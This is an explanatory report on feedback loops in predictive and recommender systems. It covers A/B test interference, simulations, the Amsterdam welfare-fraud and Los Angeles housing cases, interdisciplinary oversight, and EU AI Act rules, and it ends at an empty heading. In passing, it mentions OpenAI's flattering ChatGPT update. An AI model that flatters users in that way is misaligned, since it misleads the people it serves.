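Users of a recommender system can affect each other through the data its algorithms learn from. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies tests in which two algorithms learn from the same pool of data. The company wants to compare what happens when everyone has the new algorithm with what happens when nobody does, but during the test only some users have it. If the new algorithm promotes recent videos, the old algorithm can learn from the resulting clicks which recent videos are good. This improves the old algorithm's recommendations and reduces the measured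 difference between the two.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in a test on a large recommender. The test assigned whole countries either to an algorithm that promoted recent content or to the ordinary algorithm. Among countries with the ordinary algorithm, those whose viewing before the test had overlapped more with the other group's engaged more with the promoted content. Countries with similar viewing may be alike in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

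One remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own users' data, but this leaves both with less data, which may harm one's performance more than the other's. A stricter design also divides the videos between the two groups, leaving each algorithm with even less data and fewer videos to recommend. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls complete isolation "often infeasible in practice". A third design assigns whole clusters of similar users to an algorithm at random. Because users mostly influence others in their cluster, this reduces the interference but doesn't remove it.

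That would mean randomising whole clinics, which would give a less precise result because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. With 250 high-risk patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.02 between them, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,700 unrelated ones.

### Measures that change with the system

A patient who walks out after an hour's wait may appear in the records as having missed her appointment. If staff recorded walkouts differently before the launch, part of the 9-point rise comes from the change in recording. A holdout doesn't solve this, because fewer holdout patients face such long waits.

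*Measuring algorithmically infused societies* (Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for social science in general. It describes data as "collected under the algorithm" when a system has shaped the behaviour that researchers observe. Sociologists, for example, have long studied how people befriend others like themselves. On a platform that recommends friends, the share of similar friends reflects both people's preferences and the recommendations. Platforms also change their algorithms without notice and show different versions to different users, so the same measure can mean different things for different users or in different years.

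Wagner and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of data, such as surveys, records of behaviour and experiments. The clinics could phone a sample of patients and ask what happened. Patients misremember, and may not want to admit that they forgot, but their errors are unlikely to match the receptionists' errors.

### Simulating a loop before it happens

An institution may want to know about a loop before anyone is exposed to it. Kondor and colleagues argue for using agent-based models in AI risk assessment. These models simulate many individual actors who follow stated rules, and the researcher observes the collective result. Existing assessments mostly start from a list of known risks and represent the interactions between those risks poorly, so they can miss harm that builds up from several seemingly negligible effects.

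They illustrate this with a simulated professional network of 2,000 people, 30% of whom belong to a minority. Both groups link mainly to their own members. Everyone is ranked by PageRank, an algorithm that scores people by the links they receive and gives more weight to links from highly ranked people. In each round, five links break and re-form, preferentially to people near the top, before PageRank runs again. After 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top tenth had fallen from 23.4% to 21.8%. At the start, the minority made up 30% of the top 56% of the ranking, matching its share of the network, but by the end it reached 30% only when the top 71% was counted.

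Most of the minority's disadvantage came from the original network. The minority was 6.6 points short of its population share before the feedback began, and the next 60 rounds widened the gap by another 1.6 points. In *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks*, a news item from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, co-author Fariba Karimi says that long-term risks can grow exponentially, but the simulation shows a much milder decline. The simulation also assumes that people prefer highly ranked contacts. Kondor and colleagues cite evidence that rank affects what people click on, but choosing a colleague may be different.

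*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) stresses that complex systems are inherently unpredictable because small changes in them can have very different overall effects. This is a reason to look beyond a list of separate risks and to distrust any single simulated forecast.

As with the simulated recommenders, the results also depend on the rules that researchers choose. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated four officers who meet 1,000 residents and get biased advice about them. Each officer starts with a belief z between 0 and 1 that a resident is guilty, and the advice changes it to

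z* = z^b + ε

Here b is the bias and ε is random noise. In the model, human advice contains this noise but an algorithm's advice does not. The officer intervenes if z* is at least 0.5. If initial beliefs are spread evenly and advice is neutral (b = 1), officers intervene half the time. By this formula, advice with b = 0.5 and no noise raises that to 75%. Noise of up to 0.25 in either direction reduces it to about 73%, and noise of up to 0.5 reduces it to about 67%. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that noisy human advice can reduce the effect of bias.

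The result follows from the formula, so the simulation can't confirm that officers behave this way. Real officers might trust a colleague more than a machine, or ignore an adviser who gives contradictory advice. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied present their findings as predictions for experiments to test.

Different rules can produce the same totals, so checking such a model against past totals isn't enough to validate it. With a staggered start, researchers could run a harder test by setting the rules using the first 20 clinics, publishing a forecast for the other 20 and comparing it with what happens there. Until someone does this, the simulation can help the clinics choose what to watch, but it can't show that double-booking is safe.

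People who know the situation can also challenge the rules. Kondor and colleagues describe a frequently flooded British town where residents opposed the official flood defences. Residents and scientists formed a "competency group" and reworked the flood models together. They came up with a plan to store more water upstream, which became popular in the region. Kondor and colleagues suggest similar groups for AI systems as large as Ofqual's, though they acknowledge that the process is slow and expensive.

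### Common patterns and what nobody can predict

Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, review feedback between people and algorithms that adapt to them, and name six common patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | A person's behaviour becomes more like her past behaviour | A phone keyboard suggests her usual words |
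| Herding | Popular things attract more attention | Reddit's ranking spread stolen photographs of an actor |
| Suppressing | Some people's options or views disappear from sight | Job advertisements reach fewer women |
| Clustering | Similar strangers come together | Patients find others with their illness; hate groups find recruits |
| Dividing | Groups separate and grow hostile | Political polarization |
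| Optimizing | The system steers people to benefit someone else | Uber nudges drivers to take fewer breaks |

The patterns are named for their results, not their causes, so recognising one isn't enough to choose a remedy. They also aren't always harmful. Herding spread the Black Lives Matter hashtags as well as the stolen photographs.

An auditor can test an adaptive algorithm for bias by comparing its output with an independent estimate, as researchers did with drug use in Oakland. Matias and Wright therefore go too far when they claim that such algorithms can't be tested for bias because they reflect society like a mirror. Their view of prediction is better supported. They cite scientists who wrote in 2021 that nobody could tell whether a given algorithm would help or hinder the spread of misinformation. Experiments on Facebook and X have since measured the effects of particular feeds,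 but researchers still have no general theory for predicting what a new one will do.

### Correcting the loop

Every correction depends on an assumption about how people will respond. Slower retraining, for example, assumes that people finish reacting to one model before the next one is deployed. It can stop the overcorrection that occurs when retraining fails to converge. But it wouldn't help the clinics' patients, because double-booking lengthens their waits even if nobody retrains the model. Slower retraining would also leave the old model in use as the outside world changed, making it less accurate.

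Deliberate exploration, such as the random loans, assumes that people respond to an occasional exception as they would if it became standard practice. A clinic that spares one patient in 50 from double-booking learns how those patients behave in a crowded waiting room. If it spared everyone, the room would be emptier and patients might behave differently. Similarly, someone may enjoy one unfamiliar video among her favourites but close the app if every video is unfamiliar.

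Reweighting, as in the correction for uneven patrols, assumes that the few people a system selected from a group behave like the many similar people it didn't. It fails if staff made exceptions for reasons they never recorded. Brennan and colleagues describe a version for recommenders that gives less weight to data that one algorithm would probably not have collected without the other. This version requires the probability that each algorithm would recommend each item, which can be hard to estimate. Reweighting also corrects only for which cases enter the data, not for how a decision affected the outcome. If a borrower defaulted because the loan was expensive, reweighting doesn't remove that default from the records.

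A company can also change the objective, meaning what the system tries to achieve or promote. This works only if people don't find another route to the old result. Matias and Wright describe how, in 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content promoting self-harm and eating disorders, but the people promoting it adapted and became more popular. In another case, a Reddit community found ways to keep harmful content from rising in the rankings by influencing its members' behaviour, without changing the software. Two cases can't show which approach usually works better, but the Reddit community took people's reactions into account from the start.

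Limits on use depend on staff and other institutions respecting them. Matias and Wright report that police in Chicago described a list of people at risk of involvement in violence as a way to improve community support, but officers used it to target people. They also report that immigration agents detained a man with no criminal record who had been put on the list because he was injured in a drive-by shooting. Software can enforce some limits directly. Stock exchanges, for example, have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices swing too fast, on the assumption that a pause calms traders. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. Collecting less data is another common proposal, but Matias and Wright found no evidence that it steers feedback in a better direction.

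Chicago stopped using the list in 2020, after years of lawsuits, critical research and public pressure. Withdrawal is the right choice when a system does serious harm and nobody knows how to fix it, provided that whatever replaces it does less harm. Matias and Wright warn, for example, that banning biased moderation software could expose millions of people to threats that the software now removes. Switching a system off also doesn't undo everything it has done. If the clinics stopped double-booking tomorrow, some patients would still have lost the habit of coming, and a year of missed appointments would still be in the records available to train the next model. If the clinics stopped at different times, in random order, they could at least measure how much of the damage goes away by itself.

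## Why oversight needs social as well as technical expertise

A statistician could run most of the tests in the clinic example without visiting a clinic. But she could mistake a change in record-keeping for a change in behaviour unless a receptionist told her how staff now record walkouts.

Calls for engineers and social scientists to work together are common, and usually quite general. Written out as an argument, the case has four premises:

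1. The course of a feedback loop depends on how people respond to the system.
2. Data gathered before the system went into use do not contain that response.
3. Studying the response takes research methods and local knowledge that model builders often lack.
4. Choosing among the possible outcomes is a value judgement, and the people affected have a claim to take part in it.

People's responses clearly matter. In the school example, the same retraining rule led to very different dropout rates, depending only on how pupils reacted to the forecast. Old data collected under an earlier model does include people's responses to that model, but it may be a poor guide to how they will respond to a new model that works differently.

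The argument so far shows only that an institution has to collect new data after launch, which its engineers can do alone. The case for social scientists is that they have long experience with surveys, interviews and field experiments, and with people who change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Engineers can learn these methods too, so this is an argument for having these skills on the team, whether or not anyone has a social science degree.

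The need for local knowledge is a reason to involve practitioners, such as receptionists, who know how records are created and what staff actually do with a score. It is also a reason to ask patients, who know why they missed their appointments.

The argument from values justifies giving affected members of the public a say, but giving any one group a veto requires a further argument. A trial might show that double-booking fills 300 more appointments a month and makes 400 patients wait an extra hour. No method can determine from those two numbers whether to double-book, and neither the statistician nor the receptionist has special authority to decide. The patients who wait have a strong claim to be heard, but so do the people who get the 300 appointments.

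Social scientists also have gaps in their knowledge. Veale, in *Shadow of the smart machine*, complains that computer scientists judge algorithms by speed and a narrow kind of accuracy, while social scientists tend to treat them as distant black boxes. A sociologist who doesn't know that a model retrains every night could miss a feedback loop as easily as an engineer who has never visited the place where the model is used.

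### The ripple effect trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five mistakes that computer scientists make when they treat fairness as a property of software. One, the "ripple effect trap", is failing to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters.

One example is the risk score that some American courts use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A technical description of the system covers the defendant's features, the estimated chance that he will miss a court date, and perhaps the error rate for each racial group. It leaves out the judge, who makes the decision. She may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because she resents a private company's influence over her work. Her response may also change as she sees more scores.

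Judges can undo a tool's fairness guarantee when they overrule its recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges overrule it and release 15 of the 30 in the first group, but only 6 of the 30 in the second. The court then detains 15 people from the first group and 24 from the second, even though the tool treated the groups equally. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so the next model will have 15 high-scoring people to learn from in the first group and 6 in the second.

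Selbst and colleagues also describe changes that would not show up in error rates. A sentencing score that measures the risk of reoffending may draw attention away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, because it puts a number on only one of them. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire that asks how many of their friends have been arrested, so a model built on honest answers would give them unreliable scores. If officials adopt a tool to reduce the number of people in jail, a new government could use it to increase that number after a local election.

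People can also use new equipment to gain an advantage in an existing dispute. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two similar hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already competing for authority, and they began to fight over who could run the machines and interpret the images.

These examples are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a theory that predicts what will happen. Judges might defer or resist, for instance, and the paper gives no rule for telling which. Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend pilot studies and help from domain experts. They also want designers to check that the problem remains unchanged after the technology arrives. Taken literally, that condition would exclude a hospital model that works by preventing readmissions, since its success changes which patients need help. Requiring someone to keep measuring the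 change would be more practical.

### Why not just run experiments?

The argument assumes that somebody needs to understand how people respond. In *On Building Better Mousetraps and Understanding the Human Condition*, Lin (2015), a computer scientist who had worked at Twitter, denies this for a large class of systems. Lin argues that critics of big data confuse science, which tries to explain behaviour, with engineering, which tries to improve a measured result. A dating service can make better matches without a theory of attraction by randomly assigning users to the old or the new method, comparing the results and keeping whichever method does better.

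This is a good objection because a randomized trial measures people's responses directly. The video platform that couldn't tell whether viewers preferred A or B could find out by randomly varying the order of the two videos, and a sociologist could tell it nothing more. Lin seems to be right about choices like that, where results come quickly and little is at stake.

Lin limits his claim largely to social media and online behaviour, and says that higher-stakes uses need much more care. He also admits that the right measure is often hard to find, and that using a bad one can mean losing long-term growth for a short-term gain.

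The designers of an experiment also have to choose its length, its outcome measure and whom to leave out. A three-month test of double-booking in the clinics would have measured only a quarter of the harm that had built up after a year, and a test that counted only filled appointments would have measured none. When OpenAI tested its flattering ChatGPT update, the user trial looked good, but a few expert testers had doubts. Random assignment reduces the need for a theory of behaviour, but designers still need to know enough about the people involved to make these choices.

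### Can social scientists predict any better?

Igor Grossmann and co-authors reported in 2023 that social scientists' forecasts of societal change did poorly against simple benchmarks, such as assuming that next year will be like this year. A hospital might therefore reasonably ask why it should pay social scientists to anticipate what a new model will do.

Overseeing a system is mostly a different job from forecasting social trends. A forecaster has to guess the combined effect of everything that will happen. An overseer wants to know whether one system changes what people do, and can often arrange a comparison to find out. Someone who is bad at forecasting the national mood can still be good at noticing that the clinics' holdout patients share a waiting room with the other patients, so the system may affect them too.

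But accepting the reply means giving up a common claim by advocates of social expertise, that a social scientist on the team would have predicted the problem. The forecasting result is a reason to doubt that claim until someone demonstrates it for the kind of system in question. Before a trial begins, an institution could ask its social scientists, engineers and front-line staff to write down what they expect. It could later compare their forecasts with the result and with the simple guess that nothing will change. This would take little effort and would show whose warnings deserve weight next time.

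### Better or worse than what?

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, criticise two ways of talking about AI. "Sociotechnical dogmatism" treats better technology as the answer to society's problems. An extreme example is a 2008 *Wired* article's claim that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". "Sociotechnical skepticism" concentrates on the unacceptable risks of AI and tends to blame technology for faults found in most large organisations. Watson and colleagues stress that these are simplified types, which few people fully believe.

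Dogmatism, in this sense, conflicts with most of the ways feedback loops change data. The criticism of scepticism is a bigger problem for advocates of oversight, because a team of critics can always find something wrong with a predictive system. If nobody examines the process the system would replace, the team will reject improvements along with bad ideas, and rejecting a useful system also harms people.

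Social expertise is also needed to decide what a proposed risk score should be compared with. Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare it with existing human decisions and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes. An engineer who compares only two models would miss both of these alternatives.

Watson and colleagues prefer a "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means judging each use in its context, letting the people involved set their own tolerance for error, and building in feedback and redress. These principles are easier to accept in the abstract than to apply when the people involved disagree with each other, as they did in Amsterdam.

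### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

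The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an unusually thorough process. Fraud investigators and data scientists built the city's welfare model from 3,400 past investigations, using a type of algorithm that people can inspect. The model considered 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

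The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, criticized the plan after the city presented it in autumn 2021. In response, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022, however, the Council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

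The city could not answer that objection with any bias test. Suppose 48 of 1,600 applications are fraudulent. A model that caught all 48 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would still lead investigators to pursue about 78 honest applicants. The city could reply that it was looking for serious errors as well as fraud, and that its caseworkers already sent honest people to investigators. The Council's objection therefore also applied to much of the existing system, as Anke van der Vliet, one of the Council's longest-serving members, readily accepted.

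Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on recent applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong in 33% of non-Dutch cases and 40% of Dutch cases. The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second, and both calculations are correct. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is a judgement about which harm matters most, and benefit recipients have an obvious interest in it.

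To reduce the gap, the data scientists gave some past cases more weight and others less. This worked on the test data, but in the live pilot in 2023 the bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

| Who did the screening | Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on test data | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, on test data | Men; the gap by nationality had largely gone |
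| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more likely than men) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Investigators had found a problem in over half of its training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the threshold too low. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance. If half of the nearly 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between the sexes would not be very surprising.

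Nobody can compare the model's results with the caseworkers' performance on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with no baseline. A holdout group of applications screened only by caseworkers would have provided one.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the Council asked for that. He said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The elected city council had learned of the project only after years of work, in the month officials had set for its launch.

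Consultation changed the model's inputs, and testing gave the official a reason to end the project. The specialists also measured the bias of the human process, which is rarely done. But the city then went back to that process, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Its tests also missed some groups. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined.

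The project ended before the city retrained the model on the pilot's results, so it provides no evidence about a loop over several rounds. It does show how little an advisory body can do when it advises stopping. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Council with valuable input on the algorithm's design and use, but the Council no longer existed by then. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) records that the elected council abolished it that January because an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The elected council promised a new arrangement and, until then, consultation with organisations that represent benefit recipients.

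Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A team that meets to improve a fraud model is unlikely to ask this, even if its members come from many disciplines.

### Housing in Los Angeles

People in a housing crisis in Los Angeles answer a questionnaire, and agencies use the score to decide who gets scarce housing first. Black people make up 9% of the population and 30% of homeless people. In 2018, an official committee asked for research into whether the questionnaire was unfair to them.

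Rice and Young (2025), in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*, describe their team's attempt to improve it between 2020 and 2023. The team worked with an advisory board of 21 people, most of whom had been homeless, and paid them $100 for each two-hour meeting. A second group of about 15 people included leaders of the agencies that would use the result.

The researchers took advice from both groups in deciding what the model should predict. They counted a person as vulnerable if, within two years, she went to a public hospital, had a psychiatric crisis, was in jail or on probation, had a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or died. They then linked 71,747 old questionnaires to county records of these events.

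The community had also asked for a shorter interview, so the first version had only nine questions. Both groups objected that it neglected drug use and mental health. Some questions on those topics had dropped out because their answers overlapped with answers to other questions, which made them look statistically unnecessary. The researchers refitted the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, listed every question that had contributed at least once, and ended up with a 19-question version.

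The longer version was 11% more accurate on data the team had set aside for a final test. The team measured racial bias by false negatives, meaning vulnerable people whom the tool classed as not vulnerable. This bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients.

An engineer could have found the same improvement by testing longer questionnaires. The researchers had kept theirs short because they were trying to do what the community wanted. The two groups contributed by telling them, after seeing what a short interview left out, that they preferred the long one. If the researchers had consulted them only once, at the start, the tool would have been worse.

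Board members also thought that some clients hid drug use, time in jail or experiences of violence because they distrusted the interview. They rewrote questions, voted on the wording and acted out interviews to show the researchers how to ask. This was probably an improvement, but it makes the accuracy figures less reliable because they are based on answers to the old questions. If clients now disclose more, their answers will differ from the data on which the researchers fitted the model, a distribution shift that the team deliberately caused. Checking how well the scores work now requires outcomes from clients who answered the new questions.

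Participation did not fix a weakness in the choice of outcome. Someone who avoids hospitals and has no contact with the police may be in great danger but still look safe in county records. Housing could also create a feedback loop like the one with hospital readmissions. If a home keeps a high-scoring person out of hospital, her high score will look like a mistake, so the agencies would need to record who got housing before anyone retrained the model.

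Nine community organisations tried out the new questionnaire, and both staff and clients received it well. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority has since moved to adopt it. Better ranking doesn't increase the number of homes, though, and Rice and Young write that the questionnaire's effect on who gets housed "remains to be seen".

The advisory board in Los Angeles had more influence than Amsterdam's Participation Council, perhaps because the project began with a request from a committee on Black homelessness and agency leaders took part throughout. Amsterdam's benefit recipients had not asked for a fraud model. The Los Angeles case therefore suggests that people can improve a tool they want, but it is little evidence of what happens when they don't want one. Neither city built a second version without the outside groups, so nobody knows how much better or worse a purely technical team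 would have done.

### Who should do what

The outside groups in both cities had the most effect while the design could still change, but even the design stage may be late to involve them. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* examines the procurement tender for a public employment service's recommender system and traces how oversimplified assumptions in the requirements spread into later stages. Whoever writes the tender decides part of what the engineers will build, so practitioners and lawyers need to see it before companies bid.

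A right of appeal can correct an individual decision, but it doesn't address objections to using AI at all. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal made benefit recipients trust AI in welfare decisions only slightly more and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

Mixed teams are also hard to keep going. *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing projects tend to get large, long-term grants while work in the humanities and social sciences gets smaller ones, and proposes research centres that both sides lead. *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* (Dignum, Casey and colleagues, 2023) notes that universities promote people for contributions to a single discipline. A social scientist who spends a year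 fixing a city's questionnaire may have little to show a hiring committee.

The table sets out one way to divide the work. Every group can raise an alarm, but the groups have different powers to stop the system, because a team that can only advise may end up like the Participation Council. Engineers and practitioners can pause a system quickly when they see a fault or a danger. Affected people can force a pause and a public decision. One named official who does not run the project then decides whether to end the system permanently and must publish the reasons. Affected people might still not get their way, but in Amsterdam this arrangement would have led to a public decision on proportionality in March 2022, before the city spent another year and a half on the model.

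| | Design | Trial | Use | Review | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Build the model and a log of scores, versions and decisions | Run the random assignment and protect the holdout group | Track errors by group; enforce limits in software | Test whether retraining makes the harm grow | Pause at once for a technical fault |
| Social scientists | Write down how people might respond | Choose the outcomes and duration; interview participants | Run surveys that don't depend on the system's own records | Separate the system's effects from outside causes | Trigger a review by publishing their findings |
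| Domain practitioners | Explain how records arise and what staff do with scores | Report workarounds and surprises | Overrule single decisions and record why | Describe what would replace the system | Pause locally if someone is in danger |
| Lawyers | Check the legal basis; put access to data and stopping rules in the contract | Check consent and the protection of participants | Make sure appeals work | Check whether the purpose has changed | Block unlawful use |
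| Affected people | Help decide whether to build it and which errors matter most | Judge whether the burden on participants is acceptable | Report harm and contest decisions | Help decide whether it continues | Force a pause and a public decision |
| Named official | Approve or refuse the project | Set the conditions for going further | Answer for the system in public | Publish the decision and the reasons | End it permanently |

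## Rules and bodies that oversee these systems

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to stop its welfare model, but it had no legal power to make the city follow that advice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 now gives some people and institutions such powers, and it explicitly mentions feedback loops.

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop systems and sell them or put them into service, and deployers, which use them. A city that builds and uses its own model is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, lending, policing and public benefits.

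### What the AI Act requires on feedback

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act as it now stands. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into use. Providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

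This leaves out fixed models, though people adapt to those too. For example, loan applicants can learn to raise their scores even when the model never changes.

It is less clear whether a model continues to learn if engineers retrain it once a year, as Wisconsin did. It does on a broad reading, but a narrow reading includes only systems that update themselves. Under the narrow reading, the provider might need a new official check for each version, unless it had already described the yearly retraining in the first check.

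The outputs also have to be "possibly biased". A regulator could call the school's accurate but harmful dropout forecast biased in a broad sense, but the usual tests for bias would not detect the problem. And a forecast of where burglaries will happen may not be covered by the high-risk rules at all, since the Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly concerns assessments of individuals.

Two other articles fill part of the gap. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This applies to fixed models as well, so a company that trains a model on records from years when an older model was in use would have to consider the older model's influence on those records. But Article 10 concerns the training data, which is collected before people react to the new model.

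Article 9 requires providers to manage risks for as long as a system is in use, including risks that only monitoring reveals. This is probably the best legal basis for dealing with a feedback loop in a fixed model. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If double-booking overcrowds a clinic's waiting room and patients stay away, the software company could argue that the clinic chose to double-book.

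### Who has to watch

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

These powers work best against mistakes that are visible in a single case. The police captain in King and Mertens' example would have had no reason to use them, because the extra patrols made random forecasts look accurate. Article 14 mentions "unexpected performance", but a self-fulfilling prediction doesn't look unexpected, because it makes the outcome match the forecast.

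The Act doesn't specify what the overseers should be competent in. It does require the national authorities that approve independent testing bodies to have staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, but social research isn't listed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this July, weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to "support the development" of that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

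Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee it, and what they will do if that harm occurs. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

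The Article 27 assessment takes place before anyone has reacted to the system. The deployer must update it if it "considers" that something has changed, so a deployer that never measures people's reactions may never see a reason to update it. The article doesn't require a trial, a holdout group or any consultation with the people affected.

After launch, the provider must collect and review information about the system in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The deployer also monitors the system, following the provider's instructions, and must suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A good monitoring plan could detect most of the loops in the clinic example. The Act originally required the European Commission to impose a standard template for these plans. Under the amended version, the Commission will publish guidance with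 a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to the system, and also to leave out difficult measurements.

Providers and deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The harm in the clinics took a year to build up, so a clinic that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted those from the first months by the time it needed them for comparison.

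### Dates after the July 2026 amendments

According to the National Law Review, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 9, 10, 14, 15, 26 and 27.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as lending, hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
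| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Other systems already in use when the duties start | Only after a significant design change |

The legislators said that keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a reasonable argument, but a lender that retrains every month will train 16 more models on the results of its own decisions during the delay.

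Under the last row, old models could also stay exempt indefinitely. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design would not have to comply with Article 15. The amendments don't specify whether fitting the same design to new data counts as a significant change. If it does, a lender could avoid the rules by leaving an outdated model in place.

One amendment to the Act makes feedback loops easier to detect. It lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, including bias that arises when outputs influence later inputs. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

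### Risk assessments and data from large platforms

Most recommender systems come under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public health and children, and companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and changing the recommender. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks their compliance every year.

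These duties apply whether or not an algorithm keeps learning, so they cover more loops than Article 15(4) of the AI Act. But the company writes its own risk assessment and chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have technical competence and expertise in risk management, which may not include experience studying how people respond to a feed. A yearly assessment could also miss a slow loop, as the three-month trials on Facebook could have.

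Article 40 lets outside researchers apply for access to data that a platform doesn't publish. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. This route opened in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers who qualify can also study a platform's public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

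Researchers could use Article 40 to ask for the records of recommendations and retraining that most studies lack. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that controlled experiments also need direct access to a platform's users and its recommender, but Article 40 doesn't require a company to randomly assign users to different feeds. The company can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

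The July amendments made the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems built into these very large platforms. The European Parliament and Council write in the preamble that the assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act should be the starting point. They add that authorities need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. A platform could therefore refuse to let authorities use evidence of a feedback loop from one investigation in the other.

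### Mixed expertise in the American framework

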